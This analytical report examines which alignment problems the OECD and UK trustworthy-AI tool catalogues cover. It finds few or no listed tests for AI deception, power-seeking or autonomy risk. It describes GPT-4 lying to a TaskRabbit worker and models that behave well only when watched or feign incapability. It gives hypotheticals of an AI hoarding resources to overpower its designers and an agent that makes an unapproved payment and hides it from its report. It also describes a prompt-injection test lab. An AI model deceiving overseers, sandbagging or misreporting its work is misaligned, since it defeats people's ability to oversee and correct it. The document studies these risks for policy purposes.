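# What public catalogues of trustworthy AI tools reveal about which alignment problems get tools

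## The catalogues and the problems they could cover

A tool catalogue is a government's or intergovernmental body's public, searchable list of tools for making artificial intelligence (AI) trustworthy. The largest belongs to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which writes policy standards for its 38 member countries. The UK government also has one, the Portfolio of AI Assurance Techniques. An organisation that builds or buys an AI system can look up ways of checking the system in either list.

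The catalogues also show which problems people have built and publicised tools for. In *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools*, Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2026) examined the 938 tools in the OECD catalogue as of July 2025 and found that transparency was the most common aim, followed by fairness and robustness. What could we learn from a government catalogue that held many tests for bias and almost none for an AI system that deceives the people testing it?

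A gap in a catalogue may reveal less than it seems to. Tests for deception, for example, may exist outside the catalogue, or be listed in it under a label that hides them. The people who set up the catalogue may also never have had such tests in mind. A count of entries measures only coverage, the number or share of entries that address a given risk, and not how well they address it, so a large number of bias tests doesn't prove that anyone has bias under control. RAI UK (2025), a British research programme on responsible AI, pointed out that the OECD lists over a thousand tools without assessing their relevance or effectiveness, and that there is little evidence of wide use.

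### What counts as a tool

The British list, the *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), is based on AI assurance. Its guidance page defines assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system meets relevant criteria, which can come from a law, a technical standard, an ethical guideline or the organisation's own values. Somebody therefore has to decide what counts as passing before assurance can start. The page describes eight techniques, from impact assessments to formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a system satisfies a requirement. Seven of them are generic, and the eighth, the bias audit, targets a specific harm.

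In the introduction to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, "tool" covers almost anything that helps make AI more trustworthy, including software, standards, guidelines and staff workshops. The OECD sorts these tools into technical, procedural and educational types.

Technical tools are software and tests. The AI Bias Auditing Tool, added to the OECD catalogue in November 2026, is a small Python program for beginners. The user uploads a table of past decisions, then picks a sensitive attribute, such as sex, and the column that records the outcome. The program calculates each group's approval rate and the "demographic parity difference", the gap between the highest and lowest rates. If a lender approved 60% of men and 45% of women, the difference is 0.15. A difference of zero means equal approval rates, but individual decisions could still be unfair.

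Procedural tools give guidance on process. The GCC AI and Data Protection checklist, another November entry, is for companies in Qatar that use AI tools with personal data. Its 13 points cover topics such as contracts with AI providers and what to do after a breach, and each point cites the article of law it is based on. Educational tools are training or awareness material. An early OECD example is Elements of AI, a set of free Finnish online courses that teach the general public what AI is and how people make it.

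A course like that counts as one entry, as does IBM's AI Fairness 360, a software toolkit with about 70 bias metrics. The catalogue also includes benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks for scoring AI models, and trust marks, which are certificates or labels for systems or organisations that meet set criteria.

### Where the two lists came from

On 22 May 2019, OECD member governments adopted the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI. It is not legally binding. Its five principles cover inclusive growth and well-being; human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. The governments changed the definition of an AI system in November 2023 and revised the principles more widely on 3 May 2024 to take account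 of generative AI.

Principles like these do not give developers practical steps to follow. In 2020 the OECD set up a working group to find out what practitioners were using. A US government delegate, a Microsoft executive and an IBM executive co-chaired it. The group ran a survey that June and received 75 submissions, 51% of them from the private sector. It excluded ordinary uses of AI, such as fraud detection, and reports that raised an issue without offering a remedy. It kept the instruments and methods that others could use.

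The OECD's *Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2021) provides a framework for comparing tools. It describes every tool under the same seven headings, including its origin, type, scope, relation to the OECD principles and the resources a user needs. The headings were meant to structure a public database. The framework does not assess the quality of the tools, as the OECD acknowledged.

The report's sample of eleven technical tools includes five for fairness, three for explainability, two for transparency and one for robustness. None is for deception or anything close to it. The sample is weak evidence about the state of research, because the OECD presented it as illustrative and the survey went out more than two years before the release of ChatGPT. It is better evidence that the catalogue's categories took shape around tools for checking classifiers and scoring systems, many of them from IBM, Google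 and Microsoft.

The database followed within the next two and a half years. By December 2023, *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a World Privacy Forum review of AI governance tools, could describe it as a vast repository. The OECD Secretariat runs it, with partners that include the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the European Commission and the University of Tokyo's Institute for Future Initiatives. It is intended for AI practitioners and policy makers worldwide. Each entry carries tags, including an "objective", the OECD's label for the aim a tool serves.

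The OECD states in its disclosures that listing a tool does not mean endorsing or recommending it, and that it does not independently verify what contributors submit. The OECD's own pages are hard to reconcile on how much the Secretariat checks an entry before publishing it. Kaye and Dixon thought the lack of quality control across such tools was itself a danger, because a poor tool can give its user false confidence.

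The UK portfolio has a more commercial origin. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), then part of DSIT, developed it with techUK, a trade association, and launched it on 7 June 2023. CDEI had asked companies why they did not use assurance more. Its announcement, *From principles to practice* (2023), reports that some wanted to check their systems but did not know which techniques existed or how to apply them. It also puts the potential value of a British AI assurance industry at nearly £4 billion. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) still presents assurance as a way to build confidence and so drive adoption. The portfolio is for anyone who designs, deploys or buys AI systems, and its entries are case studies of a technique in use. Like the OECD, DSIT states that inclusion is not an endorsement.

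The portfolio overlaps with the OECD catalogue because the OECD and the UK government arranged for the British case studies to appear there too. If both lists lack something, that counts as somewhat less than two separate findings. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025) announced the break-up of the team behind the portfolio, with work on the assurance market going to a new AI Opportunities Unit. In July 2026 the government abolished DSIT itself and divided its work between other departments, as Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed* reported. The portfolio's page still describes it as DSIT's. If a recent topic is missing from the British list, a lack of editors is one possible reason.

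### Two groups of problems

One side of the comparison consists of the problems that the OECD principles name explicitly: bias, privacy, transparency and robustness. Most of them are older than the current generation of AI.

Bias is systematic unfairness to a group of people, such as when an AI tutor explains physics less well to a pupil whose first language is foreign. EduFair-Bench, a benchmark in the OECD catalogue, tests for this. Privacy problems arise when, for example, a clinic pastes patients' records into a chatbot without a lawful basis for sharing them. Transparency fails when a bank's system turns down a loan and the applicant cannot find out why or challenge the decision. Robustness is a system's ability to keep working properly under bad conditions or attack. The Indirect Prompt Injection Lab, a recent catalogue entry, tests it by hiding instructions in documents that a mock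 customer-support assistant retrieves and recording whether the assistant follows them.

The other group of problems is deception, power-seeking and autonomy risk. These are worries about what the model itself, the trained program at the core of an AI system, might do.

Deception here means that a model systematically causes false beliefs in people, including its developers or testers, in a way that serves some goal. This definition follows *Understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment* (2023) by Apollo Research, which tests models for this behaviour. Apollo's real-life example is GPT-4, which lied to a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to get past a captcha. Simple errors, such as a chatbot inventing a book title, don't count because nothing suggests that the false belief serves a goal. The term also excludes people using AI to spread disinformation, which the OECD principles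 do mention.

Power-seeking is a model's tendency to gain or keep resources, influence or freedom from correction beyond what its task allows. In a hypothetical example from Apollo, a research AI trained to find a cure for cancer keeps asking for more computing power and more control over experiments. It justifies each request by the search for a cure, but it plans to use what it gets to overpower its designers.

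Autonomy risk, which requires no such plot, is the risk that a model acting over many steps without supervision does harm that nobody authorised. For example, an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself with access to other software) told to free up disk space might delete a company's only backup. The catalogue has begun to cover this problem. In November 2026 the OECD added an unofficial checklist based on a list of ten risks from OWASP, a software security foundation, and one of the ten is "rogue agents".

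At the extreme, all three result in loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system.

Tests for these problems have to separate capability, what a model can do, from propensity, what it tends to do. The TaskRabbit episode showed that GPT-4 could lie to a stranger to get a job done, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use or whether an instruction to be honest would have stopped it. Apollo makes a similar distinction. If a model deceives in pursuit of a goal its designers did not want, but stops once the prompt asks for honesty, Apollo counts the episode as an instance of deceptive behaviour. It calls the model deceptively aligned only if the deception persists under pressure to be honest.

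The distinction matters much less for a bias audit. Approval rates in a lender's records show what the system did, so an auditor doesn't need to ask separately whether it could discriminate.

It also runs into a difficulty peculiar to deception. A model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently. Apollo describes a deceptively aligned model as one that acts as its designers wish when it perceives a lot of oversight and pursues other goals when it perceives little. A clean result could therefore come from a safe model or from one that noticed the test. A deceptively aligned model might also pretend to be unable to do something it can do, which would make its capability score too low.

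### Which of these are alignment problems?

People who study deception tend to use the word "alignment" narrowly. Apollo calls an AI aligned when its goals match those its designers intended or endorsed, and considers only goals that stay stable across contexts. It does not count gender bias as misalignment, because it sees the bias as a pattern the model absorbed from its training data, not a goal the model is pursuing. Nor does it count sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, unless there is evidence that the model flatters people to further some goal.

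The broad usage is common in policy work. In *Examining the landscape of tools* (2024), a study for the UK government, RAND asks how to ensure that AI systems "are aligned with human values and respect human rights", and then how to prevent harms "such as bias, discrimination, manipulation and deception". RAND does not separate bias and discrimination from manipulation and deception. On this reading, software that marks down women's job applications is misaligned because it conflicts with values that most people hold, whether or not it has goals.

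Part of the disagreement is about whether misalignment requires a goal. Those who define misalignment narrowly say it does, and they have a good practical reason. A biased loan model does not detect that it is being audited, but a model with a hidden goal might, and methods that work on the loan model may then fail. Grouping the two problems together makes it easy to assume that progress on one applies to the other.

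The other part is about whose wishes a model is judged against. Suppose a company secretly instructs its model to lie to customers to make more money, and the model complies. Under the narrow definition, Apollo does not count that model as deceptively aligned, because it is doing what its designers intended, even though the customers have been cheated. This exclusion may be acceptable for a research group trying to isolate one dangerous mechanism. It is harder to accept in a public catalogue, since the governments behind it answer to customers and job applicants as well as to designers.

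The OECD itself leans towards the familiar harms. Its post *Evolving with innovation*, which discusses the 2024 revision and gives its authors' own views, says the principles address "tangible AI risks" such as privacy violations and misuse "rather than hypothetical scenarios". The organisation deals with the hypothetical ones through horizon scanning. The text of the principles is a little more open. Since 2024 it has called for mechanisms to override, repair or decommission systems that "risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour". This is the closest the text comes to loss of control, and it doesn't suggest that a system might conceal the behaviour or resist the repair. The catalogue defines "trustworthy" by these principles, so a deception test could be listed under safety, but no principle specifically calls for one.

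The OECD catalogue could be said to contain hundreds of alignment tools in the broad sense of the term, but very few in the narrow sense. The comparison here therefore covers both groups of problems and refers to each problem by its own name.

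## How tools are admitted and labelled

The FAQ page of the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes four ways a tool can enter the catalogue. Someone could submit a test for deception through a form, or an automated search could find its code on the code-sharing site GitHub. The formula behind its score could come from a database of research papers, or a partner organisation could pass the test on from its own list. A tool's chances of being included depend a good deal on which route suits it.

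### Submission by form

The OECD asks submitters for a description of no more than 80 words, an email address, a set of categories and at least one link, which can lead to a website, a code repository or a Slack workspace. The form also has a field for the submitter's relation to the tool, because people can submit tools they didn't make. The OECD Secretariat reviews each submission before publishing it.

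The OECD states in its FAQ that it vets submissions "to ensure accuracy and objectivity", but in the disclaimer at the foot of the same page it states that the tools "are not vetted or endorsed by the OECD". Both statements can be true if the Secretariat's staff check the wording of an entry and nobody checks whether the tool works. That is probably what happens, since the OECD's original plan from 2021 was to vet the "accuracy and neutrality of information".

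The check for relevance also seems light. The working group behind the 2021 framework left ordinary uses of AI out of its analysis. But on 3 June 2026 the OECD uploaded an entry for FlowMS, which analyses meter readings to save water in Amazon's buildings and does not help anyone find out whether an AI system deserves trust. The next day it added Amazon Nova Premier, a general-purpose AI model that Amazon had tested for dangerous abilities in weapons, hacking and automated AI research. If the catalogue turns out to contain few deception tests, strict screening is unlikely to be the reason.

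A likelier reason is that somebody has to want the listing, and a vendor that submits 80 words and a link can then use the OECD's name in its publicity. Holistic AI, a company that sells AI governance products, announced that the OECD had "accepted" several of them, including an audit for businesses that must comply with New York City's rules on bias. Lumenova AI (2023), another vendor, wrote that its listing "recognizes its role in advancing responsible AI governance". The OECD says that a listing is not an endorsement, but customers who read these announcements may not know that.

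A team that wrote a deception test for its own laboratory gets no comparable benefit, because it has no customers to impress. It may also prefer to keep the test questions off the public internet, where future models could train on them. The team could meet the form's requirements by linking to a web page that describes the test, but it would be doing unpaid work to advertise something it doesn't sell.

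The OECD runs a biannual review of the catalogue, with help from the business, trade union and civil society groups that advise it, and invites organisations to update their entries. Its rule is to remove any entry that nobody has updated for two years. Under the 2021 version of the rule, a reply from the organisation was enough to keep the entry.

The rule makes sense for users, who don't want a list full of abandoned software, but it is easier for some makers to follow than for others. A company with a marketing department will answer the reminder, while a doctoral student who published a test and then took a job elsewhere may not, even if the test still works. The upload date on an entry also shows little about the tool's age. In October 2026 the OECD uploaded TrustLLM, a toolkit for evaluating language models that researchers had presented at a conference in 2024.

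The UK portfolio, by contrast, publishes case studies, so a submitter needs both a technique and an example of somebody using it. A consultancy that has audited a bank's lending model would probably be glad to submit that work. A laboratory that found its own unreleased model giving deceptive answers also has a case study, but would be reluctant to see it published on a government website.

### Popular code

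For technical tools, the OECD automatically retrieves popular AI-related repositories (projects' folders of code) from GitHub, classifies them and submits them to its own catalogue, without waiting for anyone to fill in a form. It measures popularity by stars, which are bookmarks any GitHub user can give a project, and forks, which are copies other programmers make in order to change the code.

The OECD's FAQ gives two different thresholds for repositories. The passage on automated submission requires a repository to reach the 90th percentile in stars and forks "for each AI principle", while the passage on technical tools gives the 99th percentile. Out of 1,000 repositories, 100 would pass the first threshold and 10 the second. The FAQ doesn't explain the difference, and one figure may be out of date. The difference matters because the OECD describes most of its technical tools as popular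 GitHub projects.

Suppose the search finds 1,000 repositories under fairness and 1,000 under robustness, security and safety. In each group, leaving forks aside for simplicity, the 100th most popular repository has 400 stars and the 10th has 3,000. A general bias library with 2,500 stars, which thousands of students encounter in introductory courses, would pass a threshold at the 90th percentile but fail one at the 99th.

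Suppose five laboratories use a specialised test that checks whether an AI agent hides its own rule-breaking. Each has a dozen people working on the problem, and all sixty give the test a star. Sixty is far below 400, so the test fails at either threshold. Those five laboratories might build the models that most of the world uses, but the star count measures only how many people starred the test, and very few people have any reason to do so.

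Ranking repositories separately for each principle puts the test at a further disadvantage, because deception has no group of its own and the test is ranked against security scanners that any web developer might want. In a deception group of 20 repositories, sixty stars might well place it in the top two, which is the top tenth.

The OECD's popularity threshold is defensible, because nobody could review all the AI code on GitHub by hand and the threshold does filter out abandoned coursework. The makers of the specialised deception test can still get it listed by filling in the form, but the bias library gets in without anyone having to submit it.

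A specialised test can also be part of a larger, popular package. The catalogue then lists the package, and readers won't see the test unless somebody mentions it in the description.

### Metrics and partners

The catalogue also lists metrics, which are formulas for scoring an AI system. According to the FAQ, the OECD finds new ones in Papers with Code, a website that linked machine-learning papers to their code, data and benchmark results.

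Papers with Code no longer operates. Coursera, the online course company, says the site closed on 24 July 2025 under Meta, which had bought it in 2019 as Facebook. Codesota's *Papers with Code, retired* (2026) adds that the leaderboards are gone and the old address redirects to a page of trending papers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Codesota wants to succeed the site, so it has an interest in how the closure is described. A last copy of the data remains on GitHub, but Codesota's *Papers with Code · API* (2026) says it is no longer updated. In June 2026 Niels, a member of Hugging Face's open-source team, wrote that he was reviving the site with AI agents that read papers and build leaderboards, and checking the results himself.

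So unless the OECD has switched to another source without updating its FAQ, the automated route for metrics has brought in nothing published since July 2025, though people can still submit metrics by hand. The gap probably matters little for bias, because measures such as the demographic parity difference have been around for years. A measure of how often an AI agent misreports its own work is more likely to be new, and so more likely to be missed by the automated route.

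Partners supply the rest, including the UK portfolio's case studies and technical standards from the AI Standards Hub, a British project that tracks such standards. Khullar, in *AI Standards Hub makes its AI standards available on the OECD Catalogue*, explains that the Hub shares only published standards that focus on AI, which excludes drafts, as well as standards on related subjects such as cybersecurity and software engineering.

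Standards committees work by consensus, often over several years, so this is the slowest of the four routes for a new problem. At the time of Khullar's post, the European standards bodies were writing standards to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the Hub's rule, none of that work could enter the OECD catalogue until it was published. The rule is sensible for companies that want a settled standard to follow, but it means the catalogue lags behind what the committees are discussing.

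### The 2026 call for open-source tools

On 17 February 2026, at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the OECD launched a call for open-source tools that "assess, measure, and monitor AI safety, security, and trustworthiness". Its partners were the summit, Mozilla, the French AI company Mistral AI, the UK AI Security Institute and ROOST, a non-profit that works on open-source safety tools. Developers had until 31 March to submit tools. The OECD promised to feature selected tools in the catalogue and promote them.

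The organisers were mainly worried about access. They pointed out that many tools for assessing AI are proprietary or need considerable expertise, and compared this to the early days of personal computers, when open-source antivirus software gave non-experts the confidence to use computers for work and everyday life. Their examples of untrustworthy AI were biased medical advice, inappropriate content and invented legal precedents, all of which a model could produce without having goals of its own. The announcement didn't specifically ask for a deception test, although one would have met the terms of the call and the AI Security Institute has an obvious interest in such tests.

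A specialised test still had a better chance of being admitted through the call than through the GitHub search. The call had no popularity threshold, and its organisers offered publicity to developers who had no marketing budget. However, tools had to be open source, which ruled out any test whose makers keep the code private so that models can't learn from it.

The tools from the call are also meant to inform the Trusted AI Commons, one of the summit's main products. Varsha Radhakrishnan of CPPR, an Indian policy think tank, describes the Commons as an open repository of technical resources for AI safety, spread across its contributors. It is to include evaluation tools, benchmarks, auditing instruments, methods for reducing bias, and frameworks for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. India hosts a small secretariat, a steering group meets informally twice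 a year, and contributions are voluntary. By the end of the summit month, 22 countries, including Brazil, France, Japan, Nigeria and the UK, had endorsed it, as had UNICEF, but the United States had not.

The Commons is for countries with few resources. Radhakrishnan gives the example of a government such as Nigeria's or Tanzania's, which could use shared benchmarks to check a system for fairness before buying it. She thinks this would be a real gain in capacity but warns that the Commons creates no duty to audit. If the Commons draws on the same call as the OECD catalogue, the two lists will overlap, as the OECD and UK ones already do, which would make it harder to count tools.

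The OECD has kept adding tools since the call closed, uploading at least fourteen entries between 4 and 12 November 2026. One was TrustEval, an open-source toolkit that generates new test data for every run and covers safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and truthfulness. The entries' summaries don't mention the call, so it is hard to tell which tools it attracted. Papademas and colleagues collected their data seven months before the call began, so their data doesn't help either.

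### What the labels can express

According to the OECD's FAQ, one aim of the UK portfolio is to help governments understand "where there may be particular gaps in the supply" of assurance services. The portfolio can do this only if the labels make such gaps visible.

The OECD catalogue takes most of its labels from the 2021 framework, which has 25 fields. Someone describing a tool under the framework can record its licence, how mature it is, whether it suits agriculture or tax policy, and whether human resources managers are going to use it. Only one field directly covers the kind of problem the tool addresses. There the OECD provides six headings based on values:

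- socio-economic and environmental impacts
- human-centred values and fairness
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability
- human agency and oversight

The same field has five more headings for government policy, such as investment in research and jobs and skills.

The catalogue's current objectives are more specific. Papademas and colleagues discuss transparency, fairness, robustness, privacy, explainability, digital security, data governance, environmental sustainability, and human agency and control. They also mention safety and performance among the aims of technical tools. Deception and power-seeking do not appear among these.

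The label "human agency and control" comes closest to covering loss of control. Its predecessor in the 2021 framework, "human agency and oversight", came from the European Commission's guidelines, under which systems should let people make informed decisions and should have arrangements that keep a human "in the loop", "on the loop" or "in command". These arrangements concern whether a person is able to stop the system. A test for loss of control would also have to check how the system responds when someone tries to stop it.

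Visitors to the UK portfolio can filter its case studies by five principles. One combines safety, security and robustness, and the others are fairness, transparency (with explainability), accountability (with governance), and people's ability to contest a decision and get redress. They can also filter by eleven assurance techniques, three more than the guidance page describes:

- data assurance
- compliance audit
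- formal verification
- performance testing
- certification
- risk assessment
- impact assessment
- impact evaluation
- conformity assessment
- bias audit
- assurance warranty

Even in this longer list, only the bias audit refers to a particular harm. Visitors can combine the list with filters for 18 economic sectors and 10 business functions, but they can't filter for deception or loss of control.

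The list's limits are not necessarily a fault, since any list of labels has to stop somewhere and these labels follow principles that governments had already adopted. The OECD could equally have filed fairness under human rights, but it gave fairness its own label, presumably because it expected people to look for it.

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, started from what people had written about AI risks and arrived at different categories. They collected 74 documents that classify such risks, extracted 1,725 entries, and adapted an existing scheme until it covered every relevant entry. The result, usually known as the MIT AI Risk Repository, has seven domains and 24 subdomains.

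One subdomain, "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", covers systems that use deception or manipulation to seek power, spread copies of themselves or achieve other goals. A neighbouring subdomain, "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", covers the abilities themselves, regardless of who uses them. This split is close to the distinction between propensity and capability, which neither the OECD nor the UK labels can record.

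The repository lists risks, not tools, so a category in it is no evidence that anybody has built a test. Slattery and colleagues haven't yet checked whether outsiders would sort new risks the same way they did. They found that over 75% of the documents discuss the domain that includes misaligned goals, but that domain also includes unreliable systems and lack of transparency, so the figure doesn't show how many discuss misalignment. Even so, the average document covered only 8 of the 24 subdomains, so a scheme drawn up by any one group, including the OECD's, is likely to leave most of them out.

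The two approaches are compatible. In August 2026 the OECD added an open-source governance toolkit that maps its test results to the MIT repository, among other frameworks. The OECD could in principle map its catalogue entries in the same way.

### One test under three schemes

Suppose a laboratory builds a test for hidden rule-breaking. An AI agent does the accounts of an imaginary company, where a person must approve any payment above £500. A £900 bill is due in an hour, and nobody answers the agent's request for approval. The test counts the runs in which the agent pays the bill anyway and leaves this out of its final report. If this happens in 9 of 200 runs, the score is 4.5%.

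How would the test look in each scheme?

| Scheme | Likely labels | What else would share them |
|---|---|---|
| OECD catalogue | Technical tool; "verify & validate" stage; safety, perhaps robustness | Tests of whether users can trick a chatbot into giving dangerous advice |
| UK portfolio | Technical; performance testing; safety, security and robustness | Accuracy checks on a system that reads medical scans |
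| MIT AI Risk Repository | AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values; cause: AI, intentional | Tests for power-seeking and for gaming a reward |

The MIT scheme would group the test for deception with closely related problems. Its second set of categories, which covers causes, would classify the harm as caused intentionally by the AI system. The two government schemes would label the test only as a safety tool, so a reader counting their labels would learn nothing about deception.

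If the test came in through GitHub, ChatGPT would choose its first labels. The OECD uses ChatGPT to fill in the principles, purpose, lifecycle stage and target users of the repositories it retrieves, and then has the results reviewed "to ensure data quality". It also uses ChatGPT for some of the labels on metrics. The FAQ gives no error rate and doesn't identify the reviewers. But a better model or a stricter reviewer wouldn't change the "Safety" label, because it is the correct answer from the available options.

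A tool's labels may depend on who submits it. Representatives of the organisations that made the tools chose the labels for the seven worked examples in the 2021 framework. They knew their tools well, but they also had a reason to label them generously, since a tool with more labels turns up in more searches.

A keyword search could still find the test for hidden rule-breaking if its 80-word description contains the right word. But teams might use different words, such as "deception", "honesty", "scheming" or "sabotage", so a search for one would miss some tools described with the others.

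In the MIT categories, deception, power-seeking and reward gaming all fall into the same subdomain, so a count by subdomain could not separate them. It would at least show that tests of this general kind exist.

### Counting entries that have several labels

One OECD entry can have several objectives, which changes what the totals mean. Suppose a catalogue lists ten tools. Four are general toolkits, each labelled with fairness, robustness, privacy, transparency and safety. Five are bias tests labelled only with fairness. The last is the test for hidden rule-breaking, labelled only with safety.

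Fairness then has nine labels, safety has five, and the other three objectives have four each, which makes 26 labels for only ten tools. A report could correctly say that 90% of the tools address fairness or that fairness accounts for 35% of the labels. Five of the tools deal only with bias and just one was built specifically for a safety problem, but the label counts make safety look more than half as well covered as fairness.

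General toolkits of this kind are fairly common in the real catalogue. For example, TrustEval and TrustLLM each cover at least five subjects. Types also overlap, and one risk management framework from August 2026 is listed as technical, educational and procedural.

There are also somewhat more entries than tools. The OECD has two entries for *Inspect*, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing language models, one of them under the institute's former name. The Australian government's GovAI platform has one entry for its training and another for its technical services. CREST, a cybersecurity industry body, has one entry for its AI principles and another for a charter in which companies promise to support them.

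The totals are still useful, because a large lead for one objective probably reflects a real difference in what people submit and what programmers use. But Papademas and colleagues report the number of tools for each objective using the OECD's labels, without recoding the entries. Their ranking, which puts transparency first, therefore shows how often a person or ChatGPT applied each label. A safety total of five could include five deception tests or none, and the only way to find out is to read the entries.

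## What the OECD and UK catalogues contain

When Papademas and colleagues collected their data on 17 July 2025, the OECD catalogue held 938 tools, 24 of them trust marks. They knew of no earlier systematic analysis of it. They counted how many tools had each objective, both overall and separately for technical, procedural and educational tools. For the trust marks, they also counted lifecycle stages, intended users, required skills and promised benefits. They included every entry and kept the OECD's labels, so their totals describe the whole catalogue and reflect any biases that shaped it.

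### Transparency comes first

Transparency, fairness and robustness were the three leading objectives. Explainability and digital security came well behind, and very few tools dealt with environmental sustainability. The paper states this order in its text but shows the totals only in bar charts.

Fairness, the objective that covers bias, ranks near the top of the catalogue's objectives. Privacy is not among the top three overall, but it is prominent among procedural and educational tools.

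| Type of tool | Most common objectives | Objectives with few tools |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Transparency, robustness, fairness | Explainability, digital security |
| Procedural | Transparency, fairness, privacy | Explainability, digital security, data governance, environmental sustainability |
| Educational | Transparency, privacy, fairness, human agency and control | Explainability, digital security, data governance, environmental sustainability |

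Papademas and colleagues think procedural tools suit privacy because much of the work on privacy consists of consent checklists and rules for managing data. Software suits robustness because a program can run a model thousands of times and record how often it fails.

"Human agency and control", the objective closest to loss of control, stands out only among educational tools, which are the least common type. A training course about keeping humans in charge doesn't test whether humans can control a particular system.

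Transparency leads explainability in the catalogues, and Papademas and colleagues suggest that organisations find transparency more feasible. Transparency means making information available, such as how a model reaches decisions or where its data came from. For example, a bank might publish that it scores loan applicants with a model trained on repayment records. Explainability means that a person can understand a particular decision, as when the bank can tell an applicant that it refused her loan because her credit history was short.

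Neither objective has much to do with deception. Transparency tools mostly concern what people disclose about a system, and a company can write honest, thorough documentation for a model that misleads its users. An explanation of a loan refusal identifies the inputs that affected the score, but it doesn't help anyone find out whether an AI agent has reported its own work truthfully.

Robustness is a little closer. Papademas and colleagues describe it as covering "model safety and stability", and at one point they write "robustness/safety" as if the two were one objective. In their discussion, they don't rank safety separately, though a deception test would most likely be labelled as safety.

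### Trust marks

The trust marks mostly apply to two late stages of the OECD's AI system lifecycle, "verify & validate" and "operate & monitor", and much less often to planning, design and data collection. The paper's abstract makes the same claim about "most tools and certifications", but the lifecycle counts that Papademas and colleagues discuss cover only the 24 trust marks, under 3% of the catalogue, so they don't show where the other 914 tools apply.

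Papademas and colleagues regard the emphasis on late stages as a weakness, because a company that discovers biased training data during the final audit may find it too expensive to fix. The emphasis matters less for deception, because a test for hidden rule-breaking needs a working model and so fits naturally in the verification stage. A trust mark that already requires testing could add such a test without changing its basic design.

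The trust marks' intended users might be a bigger obstacle. They are mainly data scientists, developers and business leaders, and much less often policymakers or regulators. Papademas and colleagues interpret this as industry regulating itself. A developer that tests its own model for deception has a conflict of interest, because a bad result would stop a product launch. The same conflict exists when it tests for bias, but an outsider can sometimes check those claims against the company's records of past decisions.

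### Gaps that a count of labels cannot find

Papademas and colleagues recommend more tools for explainability, environmental sustainability and other under-represented principles. They could identify a shortage in sustainability because the OECD has a label for it and few tools carry that label. Deception and power-seeking have no labels, so comparing the number of tools under each label can't reveal a shortage of tools for them.

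The paper's explanation for the pattern is that tools exist for what is "easiest or most demanded". This is plausible, and it might apply to deception as well. But the study doesn't measure how hard a tool is to build or how many people want it, so the counts don't test the explanation.

A small new count, based on reading the entries instead of their labels, gives a first indication of whether the catalogue covers deception. It includes the 20 newest entries on the OECD's list as of 19 November 2026, all uploaded between 12 October and 12 November.

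### A count of the 20 newest entries

Under the coding rule, an entry counts as a test for deception, power-seeking or autonomy risk only if its description states that the tool measures or checks for that behaviour in the AI system itself. If the danger comes from an outsider attacking the system, the entry counts as security. Each entry gets one main subject, even if the OECD has given it several objectives.

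One coder made the tally from a single reading of short descriptions, without running any of the software. If a toolkit contains a deception test that its description doesn't mention, the tally does not count it.

| Main subject | Entries | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Security of AI agents | 4 | TrustedMCP; Indirect Prompt Injection Lab; OpenGuardrails; Unofficial OWASP Agentic Top 10 Checklist |
| Compliance and record-keeping | 4 | EU AI Act Obligation-to-Evidence Dataset; xsoft comply; AI System Inventory and Agent Register; AI-related Regulations and Standards Implementation and Assurance |
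| Fairness | 3 | FAIRLENS; EduFair-Bench; AI Bias Auditing Tool |
| General trustworthiness | 3 | TrustEval; TrustLLM; RAIL-HH-10K |
| Other security of AI systems | 2 | nvTrust; MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark |
| Use of AI in cybersecurity | 2 | CREST's principles; CREST's charter |
| Privacy | 1 | GCC AI and Data Protection checklist |
| Running agents under set rules | 1 | Bernstein |
| Deception | 0 | |
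| Power-seeking | 0 | |
| Autonomy risk | 0 | |

Thirteen of the 20 are technical, one of which is also educational, and seven are procedural. Five refer to a specific law.

Giving each entry only one subject lowers some of the counts. Fairness has three entries, but counting every mention would give it six, because TrustEval, TrustLLM and RAIL-HH-10K also cover it. Privacy would likewise rise from one to four. Deception and power-seeking would stay at zero, because neither appears in any general toolkit's description.

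Two of the general toolkits, TrustEval and TrustLLM, measure truthfulness, which is at most a loose test for deception. Simple errors aren't deception, and a model could get every fact right and still leave an unauthorised payment out of its report. Neither toolkit's description includes a test for that kind of omission.

Papademas and colleagues found few tools for digital security in the 2025 catalogue, but six of the 20 newest entries are mainly about securing AI systems, twice as many as are mainly about fairness. The two counts use different methods, so the comparison is rough, but it fits with the arrival of AI agents that read documents and use other software, which gives attackers more ways in.

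### What the agent security tools check

The four entries on agent security are the most likely to be mistaken for tests of deception or autonomy risk, because they deal with agents doing things their owners did not want.

TrustedMCP is a directory of connectors, the programs through which an agent reaches outside tools and data. It grades each one from A to D, based on its authentication, maintenance, known vulnerabilities and the safety of its connection. It doesn't grade the agent, but a bad connector could expose a company's files even if the agent behaves well.

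The Indirect Prompt Injection Lab does observe an AI assistant. It runs five attacks against a mock customer-support agent, first with no defence and then with each of four defences, on three models, for a total of 75 combinations. After each trial, a script checks the agent's replies and the log of the tools it used to distinguish attempted harm from harm that succeeded.

A deception test could use much the same equipment. In the earlier example of an agent that pays a £900 bill without approval, a script could compare the payment log with the agent's final report and flag any run in which the two disagree. In the Lab, an attacker plants the bad instruction. A deception test has no attacker and checks what the model does when honesty has a downside, such as failing the task, so a model could resist all five of the Lab's attacks and still hide its own mistakes.

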